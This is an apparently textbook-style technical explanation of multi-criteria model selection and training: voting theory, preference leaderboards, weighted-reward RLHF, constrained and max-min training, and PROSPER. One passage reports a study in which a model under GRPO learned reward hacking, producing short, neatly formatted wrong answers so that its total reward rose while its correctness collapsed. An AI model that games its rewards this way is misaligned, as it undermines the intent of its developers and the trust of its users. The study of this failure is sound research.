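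Arrow's theorem only covers rules that use rankings and ignore the size of the differences. A weighted sum of the measured values can meet the other conditions. Suppose a buyer considers each second of waiting as bad as losing 20 percentage points of accuracy and doesn't care about length. GPT-4 then scores 65 − 9.8 = 55.2, Qwen1.5 scores 42.6 and GPT-3.5 scores 31.8. These scores can't produce a circle, and adding a fourth model doesn't change any of them. But the buyer has to decide how much accuracy a second is worth, which seemed unnecessary with rankings.

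### Rankings that fit together

Another option is to give up universal domain, the requirement that a method handle every possible combination of rankings. Accuracy and speed don't produce every combination, and some combinations never lead to circular rankings. Gordienko and colleagues examine three ways to restrict which combinations are allowed.

The rankings are **single-peaked** if one can place the models on a line so that, for every criterion, models rank lower as one moves away from the top-ranked model in either direction. The line might run from small models to large ones, with speed peaking at the small end and accuracy near the large end.

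With an odd number of criteria, single-peaked rankings always have a majority winner. If the criteria are ordered from left to right by the position of their top-ranked models on the line, the winner is the middle criterion's top-ranked model. It beats any model to its left because the middle criterion and all those after it, which together form a majority, rank it higher. The same argument works in reverse for models to its right. Removing the winner and repeating the argument gives second place, then third, until every model has a place.

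The rankings are **group-separable** if every set of three or more models can be split into two groups so that each criterion ranks one whole group above the other. For example, accuracy might put two large models above two small ones, while speed puts both small ones on top. In any set of three models, at least one is therefore never ranked in the middle. Each criterion ranks that model either above both others or below both. If the number of criteria is odd, a majority of them must also rank it above both or below both, so the majority comparisons among the three models can't form a circle.

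The third restriction, **distance-restriction to degree 1**, requires any two criteria to disagree about at most one pair of models. All disagreement then concerns the same two neighbours in the ranking, which is too little to create a circle. This also holds for an even number of criteria.

Under any of these restrictions, majority comparison meets the remaining four of Arrow's conditions. But the result can depend on tiny differences. On questions about human aging, GPT-4-0613 beats two other models by majority. GPT-4-1106-Preview is more accurate than GPT-4-0613, at 85.7% against 83.4%, but slower. The majority result between them therefore depends on answer length, which differs by an average of 0.027 bytes, too little to be a sensible reason for choosing a model.

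### How often benchmarks satisfy the conditions

Gordienko and colleagues combined 83 sets of models with 42 sets of metrics, giving 3,486 combinations, and tested each in all 57 subjects. At least one of the three restrictions held in every subject for 46.5% of the combinations.

That figure is misleadingly high because four of the six metrics measure accuracy in nearly the same way. They all check whether the model's answer matches the correct one, and differ only in how much extra text or formatting they allow. With three accuracy metrics, majority comparison always gave a consistent ranking. With two accuracy metrics and one for time or length, it did so 99.9% of the time, but mostly because the two nearly identical metrics outvoted the third, so accuracy almost alone determined the ranking. With one metric each for accuracy, time and length, the ranking was consistent only 81% of the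 time.

The fairest test uses criteria that aren't near-copies. Gordienko and colleagues report such results for HELM MMLU and for two collections of datasets, PMLB and OpenML, where the models are classifiers, programs that sort data into categories. The last column gives the share of cases in which one model would beat all the others if the three rankings were random:

| Benchmark | Criteria | A restriction holds | Consistent full ranking | One model beats all others | Same, with random rankings |
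|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU | Accuracy, time, length | 65% | 81% | 84% | about 89% |
| PMLB | Accuracy and two kinds of robustness | 27% | 81% | 95% | about 80% |
| OpenML | Accuracy, training time, test time | 5% | 50% | 76% | about 76% |

A clear winner appears much more often than by chance in PMLB, where all three criteria measure related qualities, but not in the other two, where accuracy competes with speed. So the restrictions mostly hold when the criteria largely agree, and a buyer needs a theory of trade-offs least in those cases.

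A winner or ranking may also depend on which questions happened to be in the test. When Gordienko and colleagues repeatedly resampled the HELM questions, the original winner still beat every other model in 87% of samples, but the full ranking stayed the same in only 76%. This covers only cases that started with a consistent ranking.

If majority comparison gives no consistent ranking, they recommend checking whether one model still beats all the others. If none does, they suggest a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. In the formal logic example, the shortlist contains all three models, so it doesn't narrow the choice. On OpenML, it left out at least one model in 18 of the 19 cases where no model beat all the others.

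### Asking people about several criteria

Accuracy and speed are measurable, but someone has to judge whether a chatbot communicates well. Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, runs a leaderboard called HUMAINE for this purpose. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes its first large round, in which 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 models.

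Each participant chose a topic and talked to two unnamed models at once. Both models received the same messages, and the conversation had to last at least three turns. The participant then chose the better model, or a tie, on four criteria and overall:

- task performance and reasoning
- communication style
- fluidity, meaning how smoothly the model handles the conversation
- trust, ethics and safety

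Petrova and colleagues derived the four criteria from a pilot study in which 514 people rated models on 30 qualities. They had expected five underlying factors, but people's ratings of task effectiveness and of reasoning were statistically indistinguishable, so they merged the two.

To turn the answers into scores, they extended the Bradley-Terry formula to allow ties. For models A and B on one criterion,

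P(A wins) = e^η / Z, P(tie) = ν / Z, P(B wins) = e^(−η) / Z, where Z = e^η + e^(−η) + ν.

Here η is A's advantage over B, which combines the difference in skill with adjustments for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. ν sets how common ties are on that criterion. Two equally good models have η = 0 and tie with probability ν/(2 + ν), so a 65% tie rate corresponds to a ν of about 3.7. A model's published score is its expected number of points from one comparison with each other model, counting a tie as half a point and weighting the participant groups to match the census.

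Like any Bradley-Terry fit, this one can't represent cycles in which model A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The system also pairs closely matched models more often, which can affect the fitted order if the Bradley-Terry formula is wrong.

### How much the criterion and the raters matter

Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Below it, the order depended heavily on the criterion. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked second on fluidity, seventh on task performance and twelfth on trust. It also ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. On average, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups.

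People called a tie in 65% of comparisons on trust but only 10% overall. Petrova and colleagues suggest either that ordinary conversations seldom test a model's ethics or safety, or that the models have become similarly safe. We can't tell from the tie rate which explanation is right, so a high rank on trust is weak evidence that a model is safe.

By June 2026, the leaderboard had grown to 51 models. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* reports that a single factor explains 65% of the variation in people's five answers, which Prolific interprets as a halo effect. But in about 17% of the votes with an overall winner, the participant preferred the losing model on at least one criterion. These votes are probably the most informative about trade-offs, but a leaderboard of overall wins doesn't show them.

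Age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of the variation in individuals' judgments. Yet DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship rank three or four places higher in the United States than in Britain, while the Claude Opus models rank higher in Britain. A small average difference in taste can move a model several places because many models in the middle of the table are almost equally popular.

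### What a single rank hides

In July 2026, HUMAINE added three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Jasmehr Bhatia (2026), in *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard*, who is not the Bhatia of the driving study, gives their ranks among 54 models:

| Model | Task performance | Trust | Fluidity | Style | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terra | 14 | 19 | 23 | 29 | 27 |
| Luna | 33 | 33 | 33 | 35 | 36 |
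| Sol | 35 | 34 | 39 | 38 | 38 |

Terra ranks 27th overall, but its ranks for task performance and style are 15 places apart, so how well it suits someone depends on whether they want practical answers or pleasant conversation. Luna ranks lower overall than on any single criterion. This can happen because some models that rank above it overall may rank below it on one criterion or another. Such a small gap could also be due to chance, since about 1,100 comparisons per model are enough to place a model in a broad tier but not at an exact rank.

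By contrast, the leading models in the June data never did badly on any criterion, but only Claude Fable 5, which ranked fourth overall, came first on one, fluidity. The scoring may partly explain this, since it resembles a Borda count. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda scores favour options with broad, moderate support over options that some people love and others dislike.

A single rank also depends on what people asked. Bhatia reports that fewer than 3% of the conversations concerned technical assistance, so they did little to test Sol on the difficult reasoning and long tasks OpenAI built it for. Its rank of 38 is useful to someone building a general chat service but nearly useless for choosing a coding agent.

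A single winner is enough when the same model comes first on every criterion, because every set of positive weights then selects it, and so does majority comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have been such a model in the first HUMAINE round. Petrova and colleagues rank it first on all the criteria in their results section, but in their discussion they rank a DeepSeek model first on style. Even a model that comes first on every HUMAINE criterion may not be the best choice for a buyer who also cares about price, because HUMAINE doesn't rank models on price.

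### What a buyer with minimum requirements should read

A buyer who knows the minimum requirements should start with measured values rather than ranks. A rank of 14th out of 54 doesn't show whether a model is good enough, and it can change whenever a new model is added. Suppose the buyer in the formal logic example needs at least 45% accuracy and an answer within 0.45 seconds. GPT-4 is too slow and GPT-3.5 isn't accurate enough, so only Qwen1.5 qualifies. The circle then doesn't affect the choice, and adding more models wouldn't change whether Qwen1.5 qualifies.

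Style and fluidity have no natural unit, so the best substitute is a win rate against a model the buyer already knows. A company that uses Sol could look at the 199 HUMAINE conversations that compared it directly with Terra. Among people who chose a winner, 74% preferred Terra on task performance and 61% on style. The company should also check how many people called a tie. If 65% did, a 60–40 split among the rest means that only 21% of all participants preferred the winner and 14% the loser.

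A buyer who serves several groups needs these figures for each group. Khalaf and colleagues divided votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) by the language of the prompt. For the five most disputed pairs of models, two different language groups, chosen by drawing votes at random, disagreed about the winner 42% to 47% of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, did much better against Claude Opus 4 Thinking among non-English speakers than it did overall.

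Khalaf and colleagues propose a robust lottery, a mixture of models chosen to maximise the win rate in the group it serves worst. The ordinary von Neumann winner for the LMArena data was Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, while the robust lottery divided the probability among four models. On votes held back for testing, the robust lottery did better in the worst-served group and modestly worse in the best-served groups.

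The calculation can also include limits on cost or delay and a minimum benchmark score, but these limits apply to the mixture's average. With an average budget of $5 per million tokens (word fragments), a mixture could use a $9 model half the time and a $1 model the other half. If every answer has to meet a limit, the buyer should remove any models that don't meet it before computing the mixture.

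## Training one model from comparisons on several criteria

A developer can train a model to do well on the criteria that matter, while a buyer has to pick from existing models. The developer still collects comparisons on each criterion, such as which of two answers is more helpful and which is less harmful, but uses them to change how often the model gives each kind of answer.

### The standard route

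The usual method is RLHF with several reward models:

1. Collect comparisons separately for each criterion.
2. Fit a reward model to each set of comparisons, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula.
3. Choose a weight for each criterion and add up the weighted rewards.
4. Train the language model to give answers with a high total, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

The penalty limits how far the language model can exploit flaws in the reward models, which are reliable only for answers similar to the ones people have compared.

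Some of the rewards can come from sources other than comparisons. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), the developers of the chatbot model Kimi k1.5 combined learned reward models with rewards based on automatic checks and a separately weighted reward for length.

Giving the rewards for different criteria equal weight in a sum doesn't guarantee that the criteria have equal influence. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) lists sensitivity to scale among the weaknesses of weighted sums, and rewards learned from comparisons have this problem too. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference between two answers' rewards is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other. Suppose 95% of people agree on which answer is less harmful, but only 60% agree on which is more helpful. The rewards then differ by 2.94 on harmlessness and 0.41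 on helpfulness, so with equal weights, harmlessness counts about seven times as much in this choice because people agree about it more.

One remedy is to rescale the rewards before adding them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method called GDPO, which gives every reward the same average and spread within a group of answers to one prompt. But if all the answers in a group are almost equally safe, rescaling makes tiny differences in safety count as much as large differences in helpfulness.

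### The best policy for a weighted sum

For a given prompt, write π(y) for the probability that the trained model gives answer y, π₀(y) for the starting model's probability and r(y) for the weighted sum of the rewards. Training maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model, and β sets how heavily it counts. The best policy has a closed form:

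π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To prove that π\* is optimal, we solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives β log Z minus β times the divergence of π from π\*. Only the divergence depends on π. It is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* maximizes the objective.

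Now suppose there are k criteria with rewards r₁ to rₖ and weights w₁ to wₖ that add up to 1. Let πᵢ be the best policy for criterion i alone, with the same β. An exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so

π\*(y) ∝ π₁(y)^w₁ × π₂(y)^w₂ × … × πₖ(y)^wₖ

The best policy for the weighted sum is therefore a weighted geometric mean of the single-criterion policies, rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1. The starting model doesn't appear separately because each πᵢ already includes it as a factor.

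For example, suppose a user asks how to clear a blocked drain with strong chemicals. Answer A gives full instructions without warnings, B recommends a milder product with warnings, and C refuses. The starting model gives each answer a third of the time. With β = 0.5 and equal weights, the policies are:

| Answer | Helpfulness reward | Harmlessness reward | Trained on helpfulness | Trained on harmlessness | Trained on the weighted sum | Half-and-half mixture |
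|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 87% | 1% | 27% | 44% |
| B | 1 | 1.5 | 12% | 27% | 45% | 19% |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2% | 72% | 27% | 37% |

The weighted sums are 1, 1.25 and 1. Dividing by 0.5 and taking exponentials gives 7.39, 12.18 and 7.39, which rescale to 0.27, 0.45 and 0.27. The geometric mean gives the same result. For A, it is the square root of 0.867 × 0.013, or 0.107, which rescales to 0.27.

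A mixture that picks one of the two single-criterion policies at random would give the compromise answer B only 19% of the time, because neither policy favours it. In the geometric mean, B comes first because neither policy rules it out. (This only works because B has the highest weighted sum. If its rewards were 0.9 on both criteria, it would come last.)

Training favours the best answer more strongly when the penalty is weaker. With β = 0.1, B's share rises to 86%, but with β = 5 it is 34%, barely more than at the start.

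Xiong and Singh credit Shi and colleagues (2024) with using the geometric mean to change the weights without retraining. The developer trains one model per criterion, runs them side by side and combines their probabilities using any chosen weights. In practice this is an approximation, because a language model writes one token at a time, and rescaling the combined probabilities at every token isn't the same as rescaling them once for the whole answer. The method also requires each model to be close to the best policy for its criterion.

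### When training gets stuck

The closed form describes the best policy for the weighted sum, but training doesn't always reach that policy. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics problems. The model earned separate, equally weighted rewards of up to 1 for a correct answer, the right format and an acceptable length. They used GRPO, a common training algorithm. The model wrote eight answers to each problem, and GRPO made those with an above-average total reward more likely.

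Between training steps 35 and 40, the average total score rose from 1.45 to 1.97 while the correctness component fell from 0.26 to 0.09, because the model had learned to write short, neatly formatted answers that were wrong.

With equal weights, a short answer in the right format scores 3 if it is correct and 2 if it is wrong, so short wrong answers aren't optimal. But GRPO can only reward a correct answer if the model writes one. If each answer has a 26% chance of being correct, only 9% of groups of eight contain no correct answer. If that chance is 9%, nearly half of the groups contain none, and those groups provide no training signal about correctness.

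To fix this, Yuan and colleagues adjust the weights during training. A reward gets more weight if it is below the average of the rewards, varies a lot or has stopped improving. Suppose correctness is at 0.1 while format and length are both at 0.95. With the default settings, the below-average rule alone would raise the weight of correctness to 2.6 and cut the others to 0.2 each. A correct answer with bad formatting and length would then score 2.6, while the short wrong answer would score 0.4.

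These are the averages over three mathematics tests, out of 100:

| Training | Correctness | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| More weight on rewards that are improving | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
| Yuan and colleagues' adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

Training with fixed weights made the model worse at mathematics, while adaptive weights made it better. However, fixed weights did better on the average of the three criteria (correctness, format and length), so a developer who cared equally about all three should prefer them. Yuan and colleagues care mostly about correctness, so equal weights did not reflect their goal well.

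Their experiment with questions that require citations is better evidence that training with fixed weights can get stuck at a suboptimal model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 37.4 on correctness and 81.0 on citation quality with fixed weights, and 65.7 and 85.4 with adaptive weights. Because the fixed-weight model was worse on both criteria, it can't be the best model for any set of weights.

The choice of algorithm also affects correctness. With fixed equal weights, correctness on the mathematics tests was 37.5 after GRPO, 52.5 after GDPO and 54.3 after PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second network to predict rewards. All three scores are below the untrained model's 55.9, but only GRPO caused a collapse.

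Other recent methods keep the criteria separate for longer. *ORPG* (2026) computes a separate update to the model for each reward, then reconciles the updates. *SMOPD* (2026) trains a separate teacher model for each reward, then trains one model to imitate the teachers. Both methods still require deciding how much each criterion should count.

### Limits instead of weights

A developer can maximise one reward subject to limits on the others, which is useful when, for example, correctness is the goal and format only has to be good enough. For a chatbot, this could mean maximising helpfulness while keeping average harm below a fixed level. Safe RLHF, by Dai and colleagues, is an early example for language models. Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) later used constraints to stop models from over-optimising their reward models. Most of the newer methods that SMOPD reviews keep the weighted sum and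 refine how it is computed.

The standard way to enforce a limit on average harm is to train the model to maximise helpfulness minus λ times harm, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. The developer raises λ if average harm is above the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, if average harm is below the limit. This continues until average harm equals the limit or λ reaches zero.

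In the drain example, we define harm as 2 minus the harmlessness reward, so A has a harm of 2, B has 0.5 and C has 0. Training on helpfulness alone gives an average harm of 1.79. Lowering this to 0.5 requires a λ of about 1.27. The model then gives A 10% of the time, B 61% and C 29%.

A weighted sum can produce exactly the same policy, with 44% of the weight on helpfulness, 56% on harmlessness and a β of 0.22. The penalty on harm is in effect a weight, but the developer arrives at it differently. Few people could say whether harmlessness deserves 56% of the weight, but a company may well know how much harm it can accept.

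The limit is still difficult to state. Bradley-Terry rewards have no natural zero, so "an average harm of 0.5" means nothing until someone fixes the scale, for example by having people judge individual answers as acceptable or not. The limit also applies only to the average, so very safe answers to harmless questions could offset terrible answers elsewhere. In the example, one answer in ten is still the dangerous one. Enforcing a rule that no answer may break requires a separate check on each answer.

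### Projection onto a target set

Limits are one kind of target set. Xiong and Singh train towards target sets defined by power means. Depending on the exponent, these sets range from requiring a minimum value for the weighted sum of the rewards (an exponent of 1) to requiring a minimum value for every reward (an exponent of minus infinity).

A power mean with an exponent below 1 isn't a weighted sum, so the geometric-mean formula doesn't apply to it. Xiong and Singh solve this by replacing the hard problem with a series of weighted sums:

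1. Find the best policy for the current weights.
2. Estimate its average reward on each criterion, minus the penalty for leaving the starting model.
3. Average these results with those from earlier rounds.
4. Project the average onto the target set, meaning find the closest point in the set.
5. Use the gap on each criterion, rescaled to add up to 1, as the new weights, and repeat.

This is close to Blackwell's strategy for repeated games, which gives more weight to criteria that are further behind. In theory, the final policy is a mixture that picks one round's policy at random. Xiong and Singh prove that the mixture's distance from the target approaches the smallest possible as the number of rounds and amount of data grow, provided the data cover each criterion well enough.

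Suppose the target in the drain example is at least 1.5 on both criteria, which no policy can reach. Equal weights give 0.98 on helpfulness and 1.21 on harmlessness after the penalty. The gaps are 0.52 and 0.29, so the next weights are 64% and 36%. The policy for these weights gets 1.27 and 0.83. The average over both rounds is now further below the target on harmlessness than on helpfulness, so the weights change to 44% and 56%. After more rounds, the weights settle near 54% and 46%.

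Xiong and Singh experimented with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a model from 2023, and ready-made reward models for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. They trained one policy per criterion and combined the policies with Shi and colleagues' method, so changing the target required no further training. In this practical version, they ran seven rounds of projection and averaged the weights over the rounds instead of the rewards, because this can give more stable results.

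With an exponent of 0.5, Xiong and Singh's method came closest to the target for harmlessness and helpfulness under all five sets of weights they tried. With equal weights it missed by 0.015, compared with 0.078 for averaging the parameters of the single-criterion models and 0.103 for Shi and colleagues' method alone. This is a weak test because the other two methods optimise weighted sums, which is a different goal. Training directly on the power mean did much worse, missing by 1.314. Xiong and Singh suspect this is because they had to replace negative rewards with zero, which left the model nothing to learn from when a reward was negative. For harmlessness and humour, their method and Shi and colleagues' method were almost tied in three of the five cases.

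The more interesting rival is max-min training, which Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) developed to raise the lowest reward. Xiong and Singh compared it with their method for the exponent of minus infinity:

| Criteria | Projection | Max-min | Higher worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, humour | 1.097, 1.297 | 1.530, 1.146 | Max-min |
| Harmlessness, helpfulness | 0.034, 0.497 | −0.135, 0.393 | Projection |

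Xiong and Singh describe their results as stable and better, but max-min did better when humour was one of the criteria. It also came closer to their target of 1.5 on both criteria, missing it by 0.35, while their method missed by 0.45. This may be because 1.5 was too ambitious, since their guarantee for the worst score weakens as the target moves away from the best achievable level.

The experiments also included two groups of users with different targets, where the aim was to satisfy both. A variant of max-min came closer to this than projection in three of ten cases. The tables give no margins of error, and the scores come from reward models, not people. Projection's clearest advantage is that changing the target takes little computation, while max-min needs new training each time.

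### Learning the weights of a whole society

Weights and targets have to come from somewhere, and different people want different ones. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, learn both the rewards and the weights from comparisons. Each person compares two courses of action on every value, such as safety or comfort, and also says which is better overall. From these answers, the algorithm learns:

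- one reward function for each value, shared by everyone
- groups of people with similar priorities, and a set of weights for each group
- a policy for each group

The algorithm starts with a fixed set of comparisons. It then runs its current policies, and people compare the resulting behaviour. After each round, it reassigns each person to the group whose weights best predict that person's overall choices, and updates the rewards, weights and policies.

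Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this in two small simulations. In one, a firefighter in a burning building has to balance professional practice against saving lives at all costs. In the other, a car has to reach its destination while respecting pedestrians and avoiding bumpy roads. The "people" were also simulated, 15 in the first case and 28 in the second. The table compares the new method with two others, averaged over ten runs. The loss is the largest shortfall, for any set of weights, between the groups' learned policies and the best available reference policies:

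| Method | Firefighter: overall choices predicted | Firefighter: loss | Car: overall choices predicted | Car: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed comparisons only | 91.5% | 46.7 | 77.1% | 18.6 |
| PbMORL, an earlier method that asks new questions but doesn't learn groups | 92.2% | 1.2 | 89.0% | 1.8 |
| New method | 96.8% | 0.2 | 90.8% | 1.5 |

In the firefighter simulation, the method trained on a fixed set of comparisons predicted choices almost as well as PbMORL, yet its policies were useless. Its rewards fitted the behaviour in the data but not the situations its new policies led to. A developer therefore can't judge a reward model only by how well it predicts existing comparisons, and should keep collecting new ones as the trained model's behaviour changes.

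The new method usually found four groups of firefighters, although the simulation had five sets of priorities. In the car simulation, which had 14 sets, it found four to six groups. Some of these groups had different weights but the same policy, so splitting them made no practical difference.

These simulations favour the method because every simulated person agreed on what each value means and combined the values by a weighted sum. Real passengers may disagree about what counts as comfortable, and the method would then have no single comfort reward to learn. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also say the method needs to ask fewer questions before it can be used in the real world.

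### When users want different weights

A model trained on one set of weights may later be used by people who would weight the criteria differently. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, studies how much worse off this leaves them. He compares training a model on fixed weights with the ideal alternative of keeping the starting model and picking the best of all its possible answers once the user's weights are known.

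Gans proves that the trained model does worse on average if some users' weights favour a different answer from the training weights and β is small enough. As β shrinks, the model almost always gives the best answer for its training weights. For a user who would have chosen a different answer, the loss approaches the difference in value between the two answers.

Suppose a professional plumber puts 90% of the weight on helpfulness in the drain example. The answers are then worth 1.8, 1.05 and 0.2 to the plumber. This table shows the average value of a single answer, and of the best of four answers if a perfect scorer picks it:

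| Model | One answer | Best of four |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.02 | 1.64 |
| Trained on equal weights, β = 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.59 |
| Trained on equal weights, β = 0.1 | 1.04 | 1.24 |

The training hardly helps the plumber. With a small β, training also makes selection less useful, because the model now gives answer A only 7% of the time and four attempts usually don't include it. This is why Gans recommends a larger β when the developer can't select answers afterwards and the weights might change.

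Selecting from four answers takes about four times as much computation as writing one, and the theorem's ideal alternative would need far more than four when good answers are rare. Gans also proves that if everyone wants the same thing and the reward measures it correctly, training never lowers the expected value, whatever β is. Training on fixed weights therefore makes sense for a narrow product with stable requirements. His results are theoretical, and he doesn't measure the size of the loss for real chatbots.

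The geometric mean can avoid much of this loss. If the developer has kept the helpfulness and harmlessness models from the drain example, combining them with weights of 90% and 10% gives the plumber an average of 1.62 from a single answer. This is nearly as good as picking the best of four answers from the starting model, but it requires running two models at once.

But some weights shouldn't be up to the user. With the plumber's weights, the combined model gives the instructions without warnings 79% of the time, and anyone could get those weights by claiming to be a plumber. A developer could let users choose between brevity and detail while keeping a fixed limit on harm.

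## Training a language model against its weakest criterion

The training methods above give every answer a reward on each criterion, so they can't represent preferences that run in a circle. Zhang and colleagues drop the rewards and train a language model directly on a judge's pairwise verdicts. They aim for the mixture whose lowest win rate on any criterion against any opponent is as high as possible, which is a version of the Blackwell winner with equal minimums.

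### Why self-play stops working

With a single criterion, a developer can look for a von Neumann winner by self-play. The model writes two answers to a prompt, a judge picks the better one, and training makes that answer more likely. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes two such algorithms, Nash-MD and online IPO. Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, explain that self-play relies on the game being symmetric. Both players have the same best policy, so the developer only has to train one.

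With one criterion, if no opponent wins more than half of its comparisons against the trained model, the model must win at least half against every opponent. This doesn't follow with two criteria. In the two-model example, model 2 can't beat model 1 on both criteria because model 1 always wins on comfort, but model 1 still loses every comparison on speed.

The order of play also matters, because a learner that announces its mixture first can secure only 1/4 on its worse criterion, while one that moves second can copy the opponent and get 1/2 on both. Like the car company, a chatbot's developer has to move first. In self-play the opponent is always a copy of the model, so a tie doesn't show how the model would do against an opponent chosen to exploit its weakest criterion.

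The alternative of training a second model as the opponent is infeasible for large models, according to Zhang and colleagues. An unconstrained opponent can also make every policy look bad.

### The maximum-entropy Blackwell winner

Their solution is to penalise the opponent for moving away from the starting model π₀. For one prompt, the value of a policy π is

V(π) = min over k and π′ of [P_k(π, π′) + β KL(π′ ‖ π₀)]

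Here P_k(π, π′) is the share of comparisons that π wins against the opponent π′ on criterion k, KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The maximum-entropy Blackwell winner is the policy with the highest average V over all prompts. (Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. If the starting model gives every answer equally often, the penalty favours opponents with high entropy.)

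An opponent that always gives one particular answer incurs a penalty of β ln(1/q), where q is the starting model's probability of giving that answer. If β = 0.25 and the starting model gives the answer once in a thousand attempts, the penalty is 1.73. Winning every comparison would lower the model's win rate by at most 1, so the opponent can't benefit overall from always giving that answer.

As β approaches zero, the opponent becomes unconstrained again and the definition gives the original Blackwell winner for each prompt. The opponent converges to the starting model as β grows.

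The worst criterion can differ from prompt to prompt, so scoring a model by its lowest criterion on each prompt is stricter than taking the lowest of its average scores. Suppose a model wins 30% of comparisons on accuracy and 70% on humour for half of the prompts, and the reverse for the other half. It averages 50% on both criteria, but its lowest score on every prompt is 30%.

### How PROSPER works

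PROSPER, the training algorithm, reduces this game to the training of a single model in three steps.

**The opponent has a formula.** For a fixed criterion, let s(y) be the model's win rate against answer y. The best opponent gives each answer with probability proportional to π₀(y) exp(−s(y)/β). This is the formula for the best policy under a reward, with the model's losses as the reward. Putting it back into the definition gives

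V_k = −β ln(average of exp(−s(y)/β) over the starting model's answers)

The developer can estimate this from sampled answers without training an opponent.

**Only one criterion counts for each prompt.** Zhang and colleagues first let an adversary choose any weights on the criteria. But against a given opponent, a weighted average of win rates is never below the lowest of them, so the adversary can always minimize the average by putting all the weight on the criterion with the lowest win rate. The algorithm computes V_k for each criterion and picks the criterion with the lowest value.

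The algorithm trains the model by regression. Let g(z) be the chance that answer z beats the opponent on the chosen criterion. The ideal update multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(ηg(z)), where η is the step size, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Computing the rescaling factor over every possible text is infeasible, so the algorithm uses pairs of answers, for which the factor cancels out. It adjusts the model until the difference between the two answers' changes in log-probability, divided by η, is as close as possible to the difference in g.

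The drain example, where A gives full instructions, B recommends a milder product and C refuses, shows one update. The rewards in that example correspond to these win rates under the Bradley-Terry formula, though in practice a judge would supply them directly:

| | A against B | A against C | B against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 73% | 88% | 73% |
| Harmlessness | 18% | 12% | 38% |

The starting model gives each answer a third of the time. Suppose the algorithm draws A and B from the current model and B and C from the starting model, with β = 0.25:

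| | Model's average win rate against B | Against C | V_k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 61.5% | 80.5% | 0.69 |
| Harmlessness | 34% | 25% | 0.29 |

Harmlessness is the weaker criterion. The model does worse against C than against B, so the opponent's formula gives C a probability of 59% and B 41%. On harmlessness, A beats this opponent 14% of the time, B 43% and C 55%. With η = 2, the update changes the model's probabilities from a third each to 20% for A, 35% for B and 45% for C.

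The model now refuses more often, so the next sample may contain B and C. If it does, V_k against the same two answers from the starting model is 0.47 for helpfulness and 0.49 for harmlessness. Helpfulness is then the weaker criterion, so the next update favours A.

With exact win rates and small steps, the model settles near 85% B (the compromise answer) and 15% A (the dangerous answer), and never refuses. A's share would be 22% without a penalty on the opponent and 13% with a very large one. All of these policies mostly give B, but they give A at least one time in eight because the method treats helpfulness and harmlessness as equally important.

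### What the theorem covers

Zhang and colleagues prove that at least one of the models produced over T updates has a value V within a constant times √(1/T) + √(Cε) of the best possible. Here ε is the regression's average squared error, and C is the largest ratio of the winner's probability of an answer to the starting model's.

C can be very large. If the winner nearly always gives an answer that the starting model gives once in a million attempts, C is about a million. The proof's exact second term is √(10Cε), so for that C, ε must be below one in a billion to keep the term under 0.1. The first term is also too large to be useful in practice, because the experiments ran only two rounds of training and V never exceeds 1.

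The theorem also assumes a convex policy class, meaning that the class contains every blend of any two models in it. A developer can blend two networks by picking one at random for each answer, but a single network of the same size may not be able to reproduce the blend.

A smaller gap in the proof is that it assumes training starts from a model that gives every possible answer equally often, while PROSPER starts from an ordinary chatbot. The gap looks easy to repair, because the proof only needs an upper bound on the divergence between the winner and the starting model, and that divergence is at most ln C.

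### The experiments

Zhang and colleagues trained the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct on Viswanathan and colleagues' checklists, treating each item as one criterion. They used Qwen3-14B as the judge because it agreed relatively often with their own verdicts. It compared each pair of answers ten times on a five-point scale, with the order of the answers reversed in half of the runs.

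Judging used most of the compute. In each round, it took about 50 hours on 16 H100 processors, while generating the answers took about 2 hours on the same processors and training took about 3 hours on 8 of them.

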